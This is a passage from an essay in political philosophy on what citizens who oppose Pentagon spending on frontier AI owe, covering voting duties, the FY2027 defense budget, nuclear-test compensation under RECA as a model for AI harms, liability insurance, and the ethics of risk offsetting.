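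Maskivker and Brennan both condemn careless voting. Maskivker thinks a careless voter should learn about the candidates and then vote, while Brennan thinks he is free to abstain. Maskivker also thinks a well-informed citizen who doesn't bother to vote has failed to help, but Brennan thinks she has done nothing wrong.

Maskivker's argument is strongest when one candidate is clearly more dangerous than the other. In the Manhattan primary, Bores and Lasher both campaigned on AI safety, so a citizen who worried only about AI could have stayed home without abandoning anyone to a much worse government. If neither candidate in a race would change the contracts, voting does not rescue anyone from the effects of the spending, though it may still count as a rescue for other reasons.

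### The chance that one vote decides a race

Brennan argues, in part, that one vote almost never changes an election's outcome. A vote is decisive if everyone else's votes split evenly, and the chance of that is about the forecast's probability density at a tie divided by the number of votes.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race with two candidates. A forecaster expects the safer candidate, meaning the one whose policies would make an AI catastrophe less likely, to get 50 percent. The forecast has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so there is roughly a two in three chance that her share will fall between 47 and 53 percent. The density measures how tightly the forecast bunches around a given result. At the center of a bell curve it is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation, and 0.399 divided by 0.03 is 13.3. One vote moves the share by 1/300,000, so the chance of an exact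 tie is 13.3 divided by 300,000, or about 1 in 22,500. (A state might break a tie by drawing lots, in which case her candidate could have won anyway. Strictly, that halves the value of the vote, but much larger uncertainties are coming.)

A single vote is less likely to decide the race when the race is less close. If the forecaster expects 53 percent for the favorite instead of 50, the chance falls to about 1 in 37,000. In a safe seat where the forecaster expects 60 percent, it is about 1 in 6 million.

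Brennan gets far smaller numbers because he uses an older formula, which assumes that each voter independently chooses the favorite with a probability we know exactly. If that probability were exactly 51 percent for each of the 300,000 voters, the chance of a tie would be less than one in a trillion trillion. With a forecast centered on 51 percent and the same 3 points of uncertainty, the chance is about 1 in 24,000. The forecasting method is better because nobody knows the probability exactly, and polls do miss by several points.

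The vote is worth this chance multiplied by the difference the safer candidate would make. Suppose the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The voter still has to guess how much the candidate's victory would change the risk.

| Assumed effect of the victory on the risk | Expected lives saved if she wins | What one vote is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 in a billion | 8 | A 1 in 2,800 chance of saving one life |
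| Lowers it by 1 in 10 million | 800 | A 1 in 28 chance of saving one life |
| Lowers it by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | More than three lives |
| No effect | 0 | Nothing |
| Raises it by 1 in 10 million | −800 | A 1 in 28 chance of costing one life |

If voting takes an hour, a citizen who accepts the third row's assumption has an overwhelming reason to vote. On the first row's assumption, saving one life would take 2,800 hours of voting, well over a year of full-time work. Voting is still worthwhile in that case, but it is hard to call it compulsory when she might do more good by spending the hour elsewhere.

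The duty therefore depends on a guess that nobody can check. A voter might reach 1 in 10 million by supposing that the new member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a law passed that would otherwise fail, and that the law would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. Someone equally well informed could put either figure ten times higher or lower. The law might even raise the risk, if it slowed down careful developers and let reckless ones catch up. Suppose the voter is only 60 percent confident that she has picked the safer candidate, and that the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good. The value of her vote then falls by four fifths, from a 1 in 28 chance of saving a life to 1 in 140. At 50 percent confidence her vote is worth nothing, which supports Brennan's advice to people who haven't looked into the matter. The same calculation supports Maskivker's advice, since an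 evening's reading that raised her confidence from 60 to 80 percent would triple the value of her vote.

Maskivker's argument doesn't depend on these figures. She argues that citizens have a duty to do their part in a collective rescue, which they can do even if their vote doesn't decide the outcome. The calculation matters for people who think they are obliged to act only when it would make a difference.

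### Apathy, protest and being kept from voting

There are at least three possible explanations for why the non-voter stayed home in 2024.

A non-voter may have stayed home because he didn't care. If Maskivker is right, he is to blame for failing to help when helping was easy. Brennan would not blame him for not voting, and might say he did everyone a favor if he knew nothing about the candidates. But Brennan's defense doesn't excuse him from serving the common good in other ways, and he hasn't tried any of those either.

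A non-voter may have abstained in protest because both parties buy frontier AI. This is a respectable reason, and in 2024 it was accurate. But officials counting votes can't distinguish him from someone who didn't bother to vote, so nobody knew he was protesting unless he told them. He could have voted in the other races and left one blank, or written to both candidates to explain why neither would get his vote. In Nevada he could have chosen "None of These Candidates", which appears on the ballot for statewide offices. The excuse also depends on who is running. Michigan residents who wanted a ban on superintelligence had at least one Senate candidate in 2026 who supported it.

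Something may have stopped a non-voter from voting. Officials may have wrongly removed him from the voter roll, or his mother may have gone into hospital that morning. He is not to blame if he took reasonable steps to vote. A double shift on election day is a complete excuse in a state that allows voting on only one day, but a weaker one where the polls had been open for two weeks. Someone whose state denied him the vote because of a felony conviction needs no excuse, since he had no right to vote.

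### Does abstaining add to what one owes?

Suppose the non-voter now agrees that the spending is wrong. The case that he owes more than others because he didn't vote is weaker than it looks, though that conclusion would be convenient for a campaigner.

The non-voter's one vote would not have stopped the spending, but he may be to blame if he was apathetic, and blame matters most when someone has to pay for damage. In the example of a 100-unit bill, the non-voter owed 2 units more than the protester under Collins's method, solely because of his share of the blame. A non-voter who had spent the day in an emergency room would have paid the same as the protester.

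Whether a non-voter is to blame for not voting makes less difference to his duty to prevent harm now. Sharing chores is a better comparison here than a court case. A roommate who sleeps through his turn to wash the dishes should take an extra turn, but one who missed it because he was in hospital needn't. Voting was perhaps one hour of each citizen's share of the common work, so someone who didn't vote out of apathy might owe eleven hours of campaigning where others owe ten. He can't make up the hour by voting twice, but he can drive other people to the polls. This assumes that he had a duty to vote. If Brennan is right that he had none, he owes ten hours like everyone else.

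The protest abstainer has to do more than either of the others because of his own reasons for not voting. He says that no election would stop the spending. If he believes that and still thinks the spending endangers everyone, he has to look for something that might stop it. He has rejected voting, the easiest method, so he can hardly reject harder ones on the ground that voting should have been enough. Beerbohm, who thinks that withdrawing from politics doesn't free anyone from responsibility, would challenge him on the same point.

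### One vote, many issues

Opposition voters can't assume that their votes expressed their views on AI. Each had one vote to cover prices, immigration, the courts and everything else, and no one can tell their reasons from the results.

Even if we knew what every voter thought about every issue, the winner of an election might not represent them. Suppose five people compare two candidates, Reyes and Novak, on prices, the Iran war and AI contracts, and each votes for the candidate they agree with on more of the three. Two of them agree with Reyes on everything. The other three each agree with Reyes on one issue, a different one for each voter, and with Novak on the other two. Novak wins by three votes to two, yet on each issue, including the contracts, three of the five prefer Reyes's position. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

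Real voters give some issues more weight than others, so their votes are usually even weaker evidence of their views on a minor issue. If fewer than 1 percent of voters put AI first, a new member of Congress can safely assume that she won her seat because of something else. The Cato Institute noted that voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to favor Democrats. That is some evidence of a connection, but Democrats were also more likely to be angry about nearly everything else the government was doing.

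A vote is better evidence of a voter's view on an issue when the candidate has made that issue prominent. A vote for El-Sayed, who named AI as the most important issue, shows more about the voter's view of AI than a vote for a Democrat who never mentioned it. But even El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and his supporters may have cared mostly about those. Opposition voters who want their representative to know what they think about the contracts have to tell her.

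### After losing, and after winning

By Christiano's argument, the opposition voter had to comply with the 2024 result but was free to keep arguing. He had reason to, because nobody could tell from his vote what he thought about AI. He never argued, so he is hardly closer than the non-voter to having done his part.

Suppose he voted for a Democrat in 2026 and she won. Her win changes his position in two ways that give him reason not to relax.

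One is that he now has more influence. A member of the majority party can call hearings, ask the Pentagon for documents and write conditions into spending bills. The newsletter Banner and Backbone quoted a former congressional investigator who expects Democrats to examine no-bid contracts and the administration's AI policy. Such an inquiry might obtain in weeks the kind of contract documents that The Intercept had to sue for. When the ability to influence policy creates a duty to use it, people whose side has just won have more to do.

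An opposition voter may stop being one after the election. If the representative he helped elect votes next spring for a defense bill that funds the AI contracts he opposes, he will have voted for one of the people responsible. He may have had excellent reasons for his choice, and he isn't to blame for a vote he couldn't foresee, but he can no longer tell himself that only the other party is responsible for the spending.

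Winning the election would also give opponents only limited power. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto whatever passes. NDTV Profit observed that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. This helps the industry when Democrats try to regulate it, but it should help opponents of spending when the money needs a new law. How much it helps them depends on how the money reaches the companies.

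### The fiscal 2027 defense budget

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and the dispute over its defense budget is the first test of what the elections changed. The administration requested about $1.5 trillion. At the Pentagon's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, the department's chief financial officer called this a 42 percent increase and listed "AI and data infrastructure" among the president's priorities.

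About $1.1 trillion of the request would come from the regular annual bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate. The other $350 billion would come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the reconciliation part includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, listed separately from $53.6 billion for drones. Earlier in the year, Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, described a $29.5 billion request for supercomputers and secure data centers called "AI Arsenal". This request is presumably part of the $46 billion, since officials describe both as government-owned infrastructure.

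It is debatable whether this is frontier AI spending, because money for chips and buildings goes to chipmakers and builders, not to the companies that develop the models. But the military already uses frontier models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, where Google's Gemini was already available. If the new data centers ran models like these, it would be easier for the Pentagon to buy more such models. An opponent therefore has good reason to count the 46 billion as a step toward frontier AI spending, though not as money already going to developers like OpenAI.

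The 46 billion dollars will probably not survive. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the reconciliation bill appears to have hit a dead end, even though Trump says the request cannot be cut. The Republicans who run the Senate Appropriations Committee have moved nearly 69 billion dollars of the reconciliation request into their regular bill, for purposes such as munitions, missile defense and drones. MeriTalk's account of that bill does not mention any money for AI infrastructure.

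Opponents of AI spending can't take much credit for this. Lackey noted in July, before the elections, that top Republican appropriators had already expressed doubts about the plan. They objected to how it would be funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that one-time money is unpredictable and slow, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. The Democratic victory made the plan's revival less likely, but the committee could still pay for the same data centers out of the regular budget next year.

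The payments that do go to frontier developers are much harder to stop, because the military buys most of its AI software out of general operations accounts. The closest thing to an AI line in the White House's emergency request in June was 5.1 billion dollars for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Citizens who won a smaller defense budget might still not affect the AI contracts. Banner and Backbone reported that Adam Smith, the Democrat who is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold defense spending to 1 trillion dollars. The Pentagon's four 2025 AI awards would take less than a tenth of one percent of that, even if paid up to their ceilings.

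At the start of December, Congress was not close to settling the size of the spending. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at roughly last year's levels, was due to expire on 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three and the Senate none. According to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap until February or March. The White House wanted one until 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) pointed out that this would leave the final bills to the new Congress, which takes office on 3 January.

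A stopgap spending bill extends the operations accounts, so the military can keep paying for AI software without any member of Congress having to defend the spending. It doesn't extend reconciliation funds, so it can't preserve the $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

Nobody in the December talks seems to have made frontier AI a condition. Several Democratic senators wanted to bar the use of new money for offensive operations against Iran. The White House asked for exceptions to pay for submarines, missile defense and a moon program. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House also wanted to protect some hemp products. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, warned that the hemp request could keep the entire bill from passing. If an argument about defense can include hemp, it could also include a reporting rule for AI contracts, provided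 somebody in Congress wants one.

Before the final bills pass, a dissenter can ask her representative for a separate budget line for AI software, or for a rule that the Pentagon must publish what it pays each frontier developer. She can also ask for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which even the Cato Institute, a skeptic of AI regulation, thinks could attract both parties. And she can ask Congress not to put the $46 billion back into the regular budget. These requests are modest, and a new majority is more likely to listen in January, while it is still deciding its priorities, than in June. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) predicts that Patty Murray, who has argued for leaving the decisions to the new Congress, will lead the Senate Appropriations Committee. A letter to Murray from a constituent in Washington State would therefore have more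 influence than the same letter to a senator who is not on the committee.

The protester has probably already written to his senator. The non-voter can write too, since a senator represents him whether or not he voted. The opposition voter is in the best position of the three if his candidate won. She can't know that he opposes the contracts unless he tells her, and he can truthfully tell her office that he voted for her and wants her to oppose them.

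## Compensation for nuclear test victims: repairing harm from a risk the state imposed

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States government exploded 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level in the Nevada desert, and the wind carried fallout over towns in Utah, Arizona and beyond. Officials defended the tests as necessary for national security. Taxpayers who opposed the tests helped fund them, and nobody asked the people downwind, now called downwinders, whether they accepted the risk. Opponents of frontier AI spending describe it in much the same terms, though the harm they fear most hasn't happened. Unlike West Germany's payments to Israel, most of the compensation went to the state's own citizens, who had to fight for it for decades.

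### What Congress paid, and to whom

The U.S. Congress apologized to downwinders and uranium miners in the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (1990), or RECA. It acknowledged that the government had "involuntarily subjected" them to a higher risk of disease for national security, and offered "partial restitution". A downwinder who developed one of the listed cancers could get $50,000, and a miner with lung cancer or certain other lung diseases could get $100,000. Congress authorized only $100 million at first, enough to pay 2,000 downwinders if no miners filed claims.

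Congress later added money and widened the scheme, then let it expire in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025 as part of a large budget law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) gives the new terms, and a clinic's guide for applicants, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, gives some of the older sums.

| Group | Before the 2025 law | Now |
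|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | 50,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| People who took part in a test on site | Up to 75,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Uranium workers | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| People who lived near certain Manhattan Project waste sites | Nothing | At least 50,000 dollars, or 25,000 to survivors |

The law now covers parts of Nevada and Arizona and all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Payments are higher, but consumer prices have more than doubled since the scheme began in 1990, so 100,000 dollars today buys less than 50,000 did then.

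The Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 08/25/2025* (2025) put total awards at 2.74 billion dollars. By late August 2026 the government had approved just under 52,000 claims, worth 3.4 billion dollars, and another 41,000 were pending. In November the department (2026) announced that awards under the revived law had passed one billion dollars, so the total is now probably about 3.7 billion, or 11 dollars per US resident over 36 years.

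### Paying without proof

Radiation increases the number of cancers in a population, but doctors usually can't tell which patients would have become ill anyway. The Justice Department's guide to the compensation program, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, explains that claimants therefore don't have to prove what caused their illness. Instead, they must show that they were in a listed place during a listed period and later developed a listed disease. For example, a woman who lived in Utah for a year in the 1950s and got breast cancer at least five years afterward qualifies.

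The amended *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires officials to resolve reasonable doubt in the claimant's favor. If they take more than 12 months to decide a complete claim, the claimant wins automatically. Liz Marrufo, a retired teacher, told a forum that her payment arrived 38 days after she applied, according to KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026).

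Suppose 1,000 people in a county get a listed cancer and fallout caused 100 of the cases. If a court required each of them to prove that fallout probably caused the cancer, none would win, because the chance in each case is only one in ten. RECA pays all 1,000, including the 900 whose cancer had other causes. A government could instead pay everyone a tenth of the full amount, but then the 100 real victims would each get only a tenth of what they were owed. Congress preferred to pay too many people rather than too few, at least within the places and diseases on its lists.

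The lists still exclude people who may well be victims. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) quotes the campaigner Tina Cordova on two friends whose prostate and bone cancers don't qualify. In 2000, by contrast, the Justice Department told Congress that the National Cancer Institute couldn't offer scientific support for adding more diseases and counties, but Congress added them anyway. According to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, a National Research Council study also did not support enlarging the downwinder area. But newer modeling shows that fallout spread across much of North America, according to the Arms Control Association's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*. That strengthens the case for covering Idaho, but it also makes it harder to justify limiting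 coverage to particular states.

The compensation comes from general revenue, so a citizen who marched against the tests pays as much toward it as a neighbor with the same income who supported them. Downwinders' taxes also help fund their own payments.

### Who won the compensation

The National Research Council's *Legislation and Compensation* (2005) traces the campaign for compensation to the mid-1970s, when uranium miners, many of them Navajo, began to organize, along with downwinders (people who lived downwind of the tests) and a union of oil, chemical and atomic workers. A federal court in Arizona dismissed the Navajo miners' lawsuit because the law shields officials' deliberate policy choices from such suits. Downwinders won at trial in Utah in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the decision three years later. The appeals judges expressed great sympathy for the victims but said only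 Congress could decide whether everyone who benefited from the tests should share the costs.

As late as 1989, an assistant attorney general denied that fallout from the tests had caused cancer. Congress passed RECA the next year, nearly four decades after the first Nevada test. The act covered uranium miners in New Mexico from the start, but it did not cover the state's downwinders until 2025, 80 years after the first bomb. By then Cordova and Tona Henderson of Idaho, whose father, mother and two brothers had all been ill, had each campaigned for about two decades, according to East Idaho News' *After long fight, Idaho Downwinders stricken by cancer can get compensation* (2026). Native News Online also credits the Navajo Nation Council. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri pushed for the law to cover people exposed to nuclear waste in his state, according to his office's *Hawley Applauds $100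 Million Milestone for Missouri Radiation Survivors*.

Most of these campaigners were victims, their relatives or their elected representatives. One exception was the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that worked with exposed communities for five years. Its *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry* cites an estimate that the 2025 law would compensate 125,000 people whom the old law had left out. Nobody seems to have counted how many people who opposed the tests in the 1950s later helped the victims get compensation.

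### The Marshall Islands

From 1946 to 1958 the United States also tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls that it then governed. The largest explosion, at Bikini in 1954, was about 200 times as powerful as the largest above-ground test in Nevada. People exposed to the fallout lost their hair, vomited and suffered skin burns, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Deal on Nuclear Testing Impacts*, and some land and lagoons are still contaminated.

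The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) excludes Marshallese claims that a separate settlement covers. Under that settlement, the *Section 177 Agreement* between the United States and the Marshall Islands, the United States provided $150 million in 1986 for a fund to address the "past, present and future" consequences of the tests. Both governments called the settlement full and final, though the islanders could ask for more if circumstances changed. Briscoe (2025) reports that a tribunal awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, and that the fund was empty by 2009. The original $150 million was about 6 percent of what the tribunal awarded.

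The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* cites estimates that the United States spent more than $500 million on compensation and related assistance between 1954 and 2004. Under a 2023 agreement, US contributions to a trust fund for the islands should total $700 million, according to the Interior Department's *Assistant Secretary Cantor Announces $372 Million in Compact Funding for Marshall Islands*. But PMN, a Pacific news outlet, reported that the United States has never formally apologized to the islanders, although Congress did so to downwinders in 1990.

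Presumably this is partly because the downwinders could vote. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah backed RECA, while the Marshallese had no senator and had to negotiate with the government that had harmed them.

### Is campaigning for compensation a duty?

Imagine a woman in Chicago who marched against nuclear testing in 1958. Twenty years later, sick people in Utah ask her to write to Congress on their behalf, and she wonders whether she owes them anything more.

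The case for saying yes starts with the appeals court's ruling. If only Congress can compensate the victims, a duty to repair the damage achieves nothing unless somebody persuades Congress to act. Stilz similarly argued, in her reply to Steinhoff, that citizens whose state has no reparations scheme should campaign for one. The woman's march doesn't count as campaigning for compensation, because she was objecting to the tests, and the government's refusal to pay was a separate decision that it repeated every year. She also gained a little from the refusal, since she and other taxpayers kept money that the victims should have had.

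On the other side, she had been right about the tests, and the United States had many other uncompensated wrongs to address. A duty to campaign about all of them would leave her no time for anything else, which is a good reason to keep the duty small. But a letter takes an hour, and having been right in 1958 does not seem to excuse her from writing one.

A more troubling worry is that campaigners can help win a bad deal. Anyone who accepts money under RECA gives up all other claims against the government and its contractors over the same exposure. The downwinders lost little, because the courts had already turned them away. The Marshallese lost more under their 1986 settlement, which was meant to end lawsuits seeking over five billion dollars. So outsiders should find out what the victims want before campaigning on their behalf.

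Compensation may also make governments more willing to take risks. Eleven dollars per resident adds little to the price of a nuclear arsenal, and officials may worry less about victims if they know a fund will deal with them. This is a reason to be wary of a fund for harms that haven't happened yet. It was a weak reason to refuse compensation in 1978, because above-ground testing in Nevada had stopped 16 years earlier, although underground tests continued.

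The woman probably had a modest duty to help, and the victims' lack of political power made it stronger. People in Utah could lobby their own senators, but a family from Bikini had nobody in Congress, so the pressure had to come from American voters, including those who had opposed the tests. She therefore had more reason to write on behalf of a family from Bikini than one from Utah, though she was probably less likely to hear from the Bikini family.

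The 2025 budget law that revived the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act also gave the Pentagon extra money. An opponent of military AI who wanted compensation for people living downwind of the nuclear tests had to decide whether to support both measures or neither.

### Which AI harms could a similar scheme cover?

In the case from 2029, a Pentagon-funded model recommends the wrong target and Congress votes to compensate the families. Given how long RECA took, expecting that vote so soon seems optimistic. The rule that blocked the Navajo miners' claims is still law, and the same statute excludes injuries abroad. A family in Yemen would therefore depend on the goodwill of Congress, as the Marshallese did.

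The family would also have trouble proving that the model caused the deaths. Suppose an officer approved the strike after seeing the model's recommendation, drone video and a report from an informant. It may be impossible to show that he would have held fire without the model. Congress could solve this problem as it did for fallout victims, in this case by paying families whenever a strike killed civilians and the military had used a listed model to plan it during a listed period.

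RECA can work this way because the dates and places of the tests are well known. An AI version would need records of which models the military used, where and when. A dissenter could ask Congress now to make the Pentagon keep them, under seal if necessary, because officials in 2040 may be unable to reconstruct records that nobody kept in 2027. Keeping them wouldn't cost much, and even some supporters of the spending could accept the request.

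She should also ask Congress to leave out RECA's protection for contractors. If a family that took government money had to give up its claims against the developer, taxpayers would pay for the developer's mistake, and the developer would have less reason to avoid the next one.

### Money set aside beforehand

The main argument for arranging payment in advance is that victims then don't have to wait for a future Congress to act. Cordova says RECA, in its early form, ran out of money a couple of times. Stone (2025) noted in a law review post that when the scheme expired in 2024, it abruptly left many communities without redress. The current version stops taking claims at the end of 2027.

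Governments can compensate victims in several ways. A fixed fund may be too small, as it was for the Marshallese. An unlimited government guarantee protects victims better, but the officials and developers who take the risk pay nothing. Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's work and charge careless developers more.

Nuclear power offers a model that combines these. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of large American reactors must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these would provide about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle any damage beyond that. Critics call the limit a subsidy, since reactor owners don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. An AI scheme would have the same problem. Insurers also have little experience of serious AI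 accidents to help them set prices, and a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

Insurance could cover a failed hospital system or a large cyberattack, but not a catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. If half of humanity survived, a claim on a bankrupt insurer would be of little use to them.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay extra damages for the catastrophe it risked. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe that might leave no courts to collect the money. The proposal works only if small accidents come first, and legal immunities might block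 it where the government is the customer.

A dissenter can reasonably ask Congress to require insurance from any frontier developer that sells to the Pentagon. But she should take care that the requirement doesn't become an excuse for the spending. A senator could say that the risk is acceptable because the victims will get paid, which would be false for the worst risks.

### If the harm never comes

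Suppose the critics are right that the spending imposes an unjustified risk, but by luck nothing terrible happens. It isn't obvious that the government would then owe anything to the people it endangered.

Philosophers of law disagree about whether a risk is bad for someone it never injures. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that it is, because people have an interest in not being exposed to danger. Stephen Perry has argued that it isn't, since a person who never falls ill has lost nothing. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Someone crossing a field of hidden traps has fewer safe paths, even if she never steps on one.

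Oberdiek's view applies to a Utah rancher in 1955. Even if he knew little about the danger and lived to 90, he could no longer choose to raise his children in his valley without fallout. The view needs a limit, because every car that passes my house also makes me slightly less safe. Drivers don't wrong me if the risk is small and I get to drive too. Fallout is harder to excuse when officials don't warn the people it reaches, and so are risks to people in Lagos who have no vote on them.

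Even if the government wronged the rancher, it doesn't follow that it owed him money. Suppose fallout gives each of 1,000 people a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, and a fair payment for cancer is 100,000 dollars. The government can pay everyone 100 dollars now, or pay about 100,000 dollars later to the one who gets ill. Both cost the same on average, but waiting sends the money to the person who needs it. RECA broadly takes the second approach. Healthy people who lived downwind get no money, but the government currently funds eight clinics that screen people who may have been exposed. It makes sense to owe them screening, since it can reduce the remaining danger.

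A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to compensate, so any payment would have to come first. Suppose the Pentagon's contracts raise the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, and preventing one death is worth 10 million dollars, roughly the figure American regulators use. The government would then owe each person alive one dollar. Paying Americans would be pointless, because the government would tax them a dollar each and send it back. Paying the other 7.7 billion people would cost about 23 dollars per American, roughly 2,000 times the amount per resident that public records show the government has committed to OpenAI and Anthropic under their 2025 awards.

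Nobody can check the 1 in 10 million estimate, and a lower guess would shrink the payment. But a payment of any size would be a poor remedy, because it would leave the recipients in as much danger as before. They would have a better claim to have the risk reduced and to know about it. In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 2000* (2000), the U.S. Congress blamed the government for failing to warn citizens and help protect them. A frank warning about fallout before each test would have helped the rancher more than 100 dollars afterward, since he could at least have kept his children indoors. A dissenter could ask Congress to publish the reports on worrying model behavior that the bill from Gillibrand and Banks would require.

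## Donating to offset one's share: can a citizen pay for a risk?

An offset reduces a risk by as much as one's own contribution increased it, rather than paying people to bear that risk. Some people who fly, for example, pay an organization to plant trees to offset their flights. A taxpayer who opposes frontier AI spending might similarly give money to a group that tries to make AI safer, and hope that this settles what she owes.

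### Broome on emitting and offsetting

The moral philosopher John Broome has made an influential case for carbon offsets. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), he distinguishes duties of justice, which we owe to particular people, from duties of goodness, which are duties to improve the world. He cites a very rough estimate that an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her lifetime, shortening other people's lives by some months in total. He considers this an injustice because she does the harm knowingly and mostly for her own benefit, doesn't compensate anyone, and could easily avoid it.

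Offsetting is his way of avoiding it:

1. Justice forbids me to harm people through my emissions.
2. If I remove a tonne of carbon dioxide for every tonne I add, or stop another tonne from entering the atmosphere, I add nothing on balance.
3. The climate responds to the total amount of gas, whichever molecules are mine.
4. So my emissions do no harm, and I owe nobody compensation for them.

Compensating everyone my emissions harm would be hopeless, since I would have to find a large part of the world's population and nobody knows how much I owe each person. When Broome was writing, offsets cost around ten dollars a tonne, so a person in a rich country could offset all their emissions for a few hundred dollars a year. Most sellers prevent other people's emissions, for instance by installing efficient cooking stoves in homes in Africa and Asia.

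Broome recommends offsets because justice normally forbids harming one person to do more good for another. He doesn't claim that offsetting is a good way to improve the world. A year of offsets might add a day or two to people's lives, while the same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and add decades to that person's life.

### Barry and Cullity's river

Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity (2021) are more selective about which offsets work. They ask when someone who imposes a risk can make her conduct permissible by also reducing risk. They imagine a river where people go boating for fun and the boats discharge a toxin that can cause cancer in people downstream. If a boater runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as her boat adds, nobody downstream is in more danger than if she had stayed at home.

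The philosopher Brian Berkey sets out their main conditions. According to Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, the boater must not impose an excessive risk by any of these comparisons:

1. With doing nothing. People downstream must not face much more risk than if she had neither boated nor extracted.
2. With doing only what she already had to do. If the town has paid her to extract 100 units of toxin, she can't use that work to excuse putting 100 units back.
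3. With a river that other people's canceled trips would not have polluted. Suppose she pays her neighbor Ned to cancel his trip and then goes boating herself. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, but she has merely taken Ned's place.

The comparison involving Ned rules out most of the offsets Broome recommends. Planting trees can make a flight permissible, but paying for someone else's cleaner stove generally can't.

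Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100. She can spend 100 dollars on extracting 100 units, which leaves 1,100 in the river. Or she can pay Ned 50 dollars to stay at home and spend the other 50 on extracting 50 units, which leaves 1,050. People downstream would much prefer the cleaner river, but on Barry and Cullity's view she may not choose it. Berkey would require her to spend at least what full extraction costs, in whatever way lowers the risk most. That seems a better rule, because she doesn't save money through Ned's willingness to do wrong, and people downstream don't drink extra toxin just so that she can avoid paying him.

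### The same people or someone else

Another boater, Greg, pollutes one river and runs his extractor in a different one. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but he has put one town in more danger to make another safer. Residents of the first town can reasonably complain, even though the other town benefits.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson argue that all carbon offsetters are in Greg's position. Because weather is chaotic, adding carbon dioxide over the Atlantic and removing it in the Congo changes which storms form and whom they kill. The paper compares the offsetter to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in other people's homes.

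In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity answer a similar objection with a lottery in which a numbered ball drawn from a bag decides who will be harmed. Shaking the bag first will probably change who loses, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to lose. They think we should judge recklessness by the evidence a person could reasonably be expected to have, and an offsetter can't know whom the storms will hit.

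John and his colleagues offer a counterexample. A mercenary fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd, then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. Even if this returns each person's chance of dying to what it was before she fired, she has plainly done wrong. But she fired in order to kill people, whereas someone who flies to Thailand doesn't want anyone to die. Barry and Cullity claim only that someone who offsets a risk can avoid acting recklessly, and they allow that her action may be wrong in other ways.

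An AI catastrophe that killed everybody would kill the same people whichever company caused it, so a donation that lowers the total risk protects everyone whom the Pentagon's contracts endanger. This isn't true of smaller harms. If a model wrongly recommends a family in Yemen as a target, research on controlling superintelligence won't have helped them. A donor worried about such families would do better to fund people who investigate military targeting.

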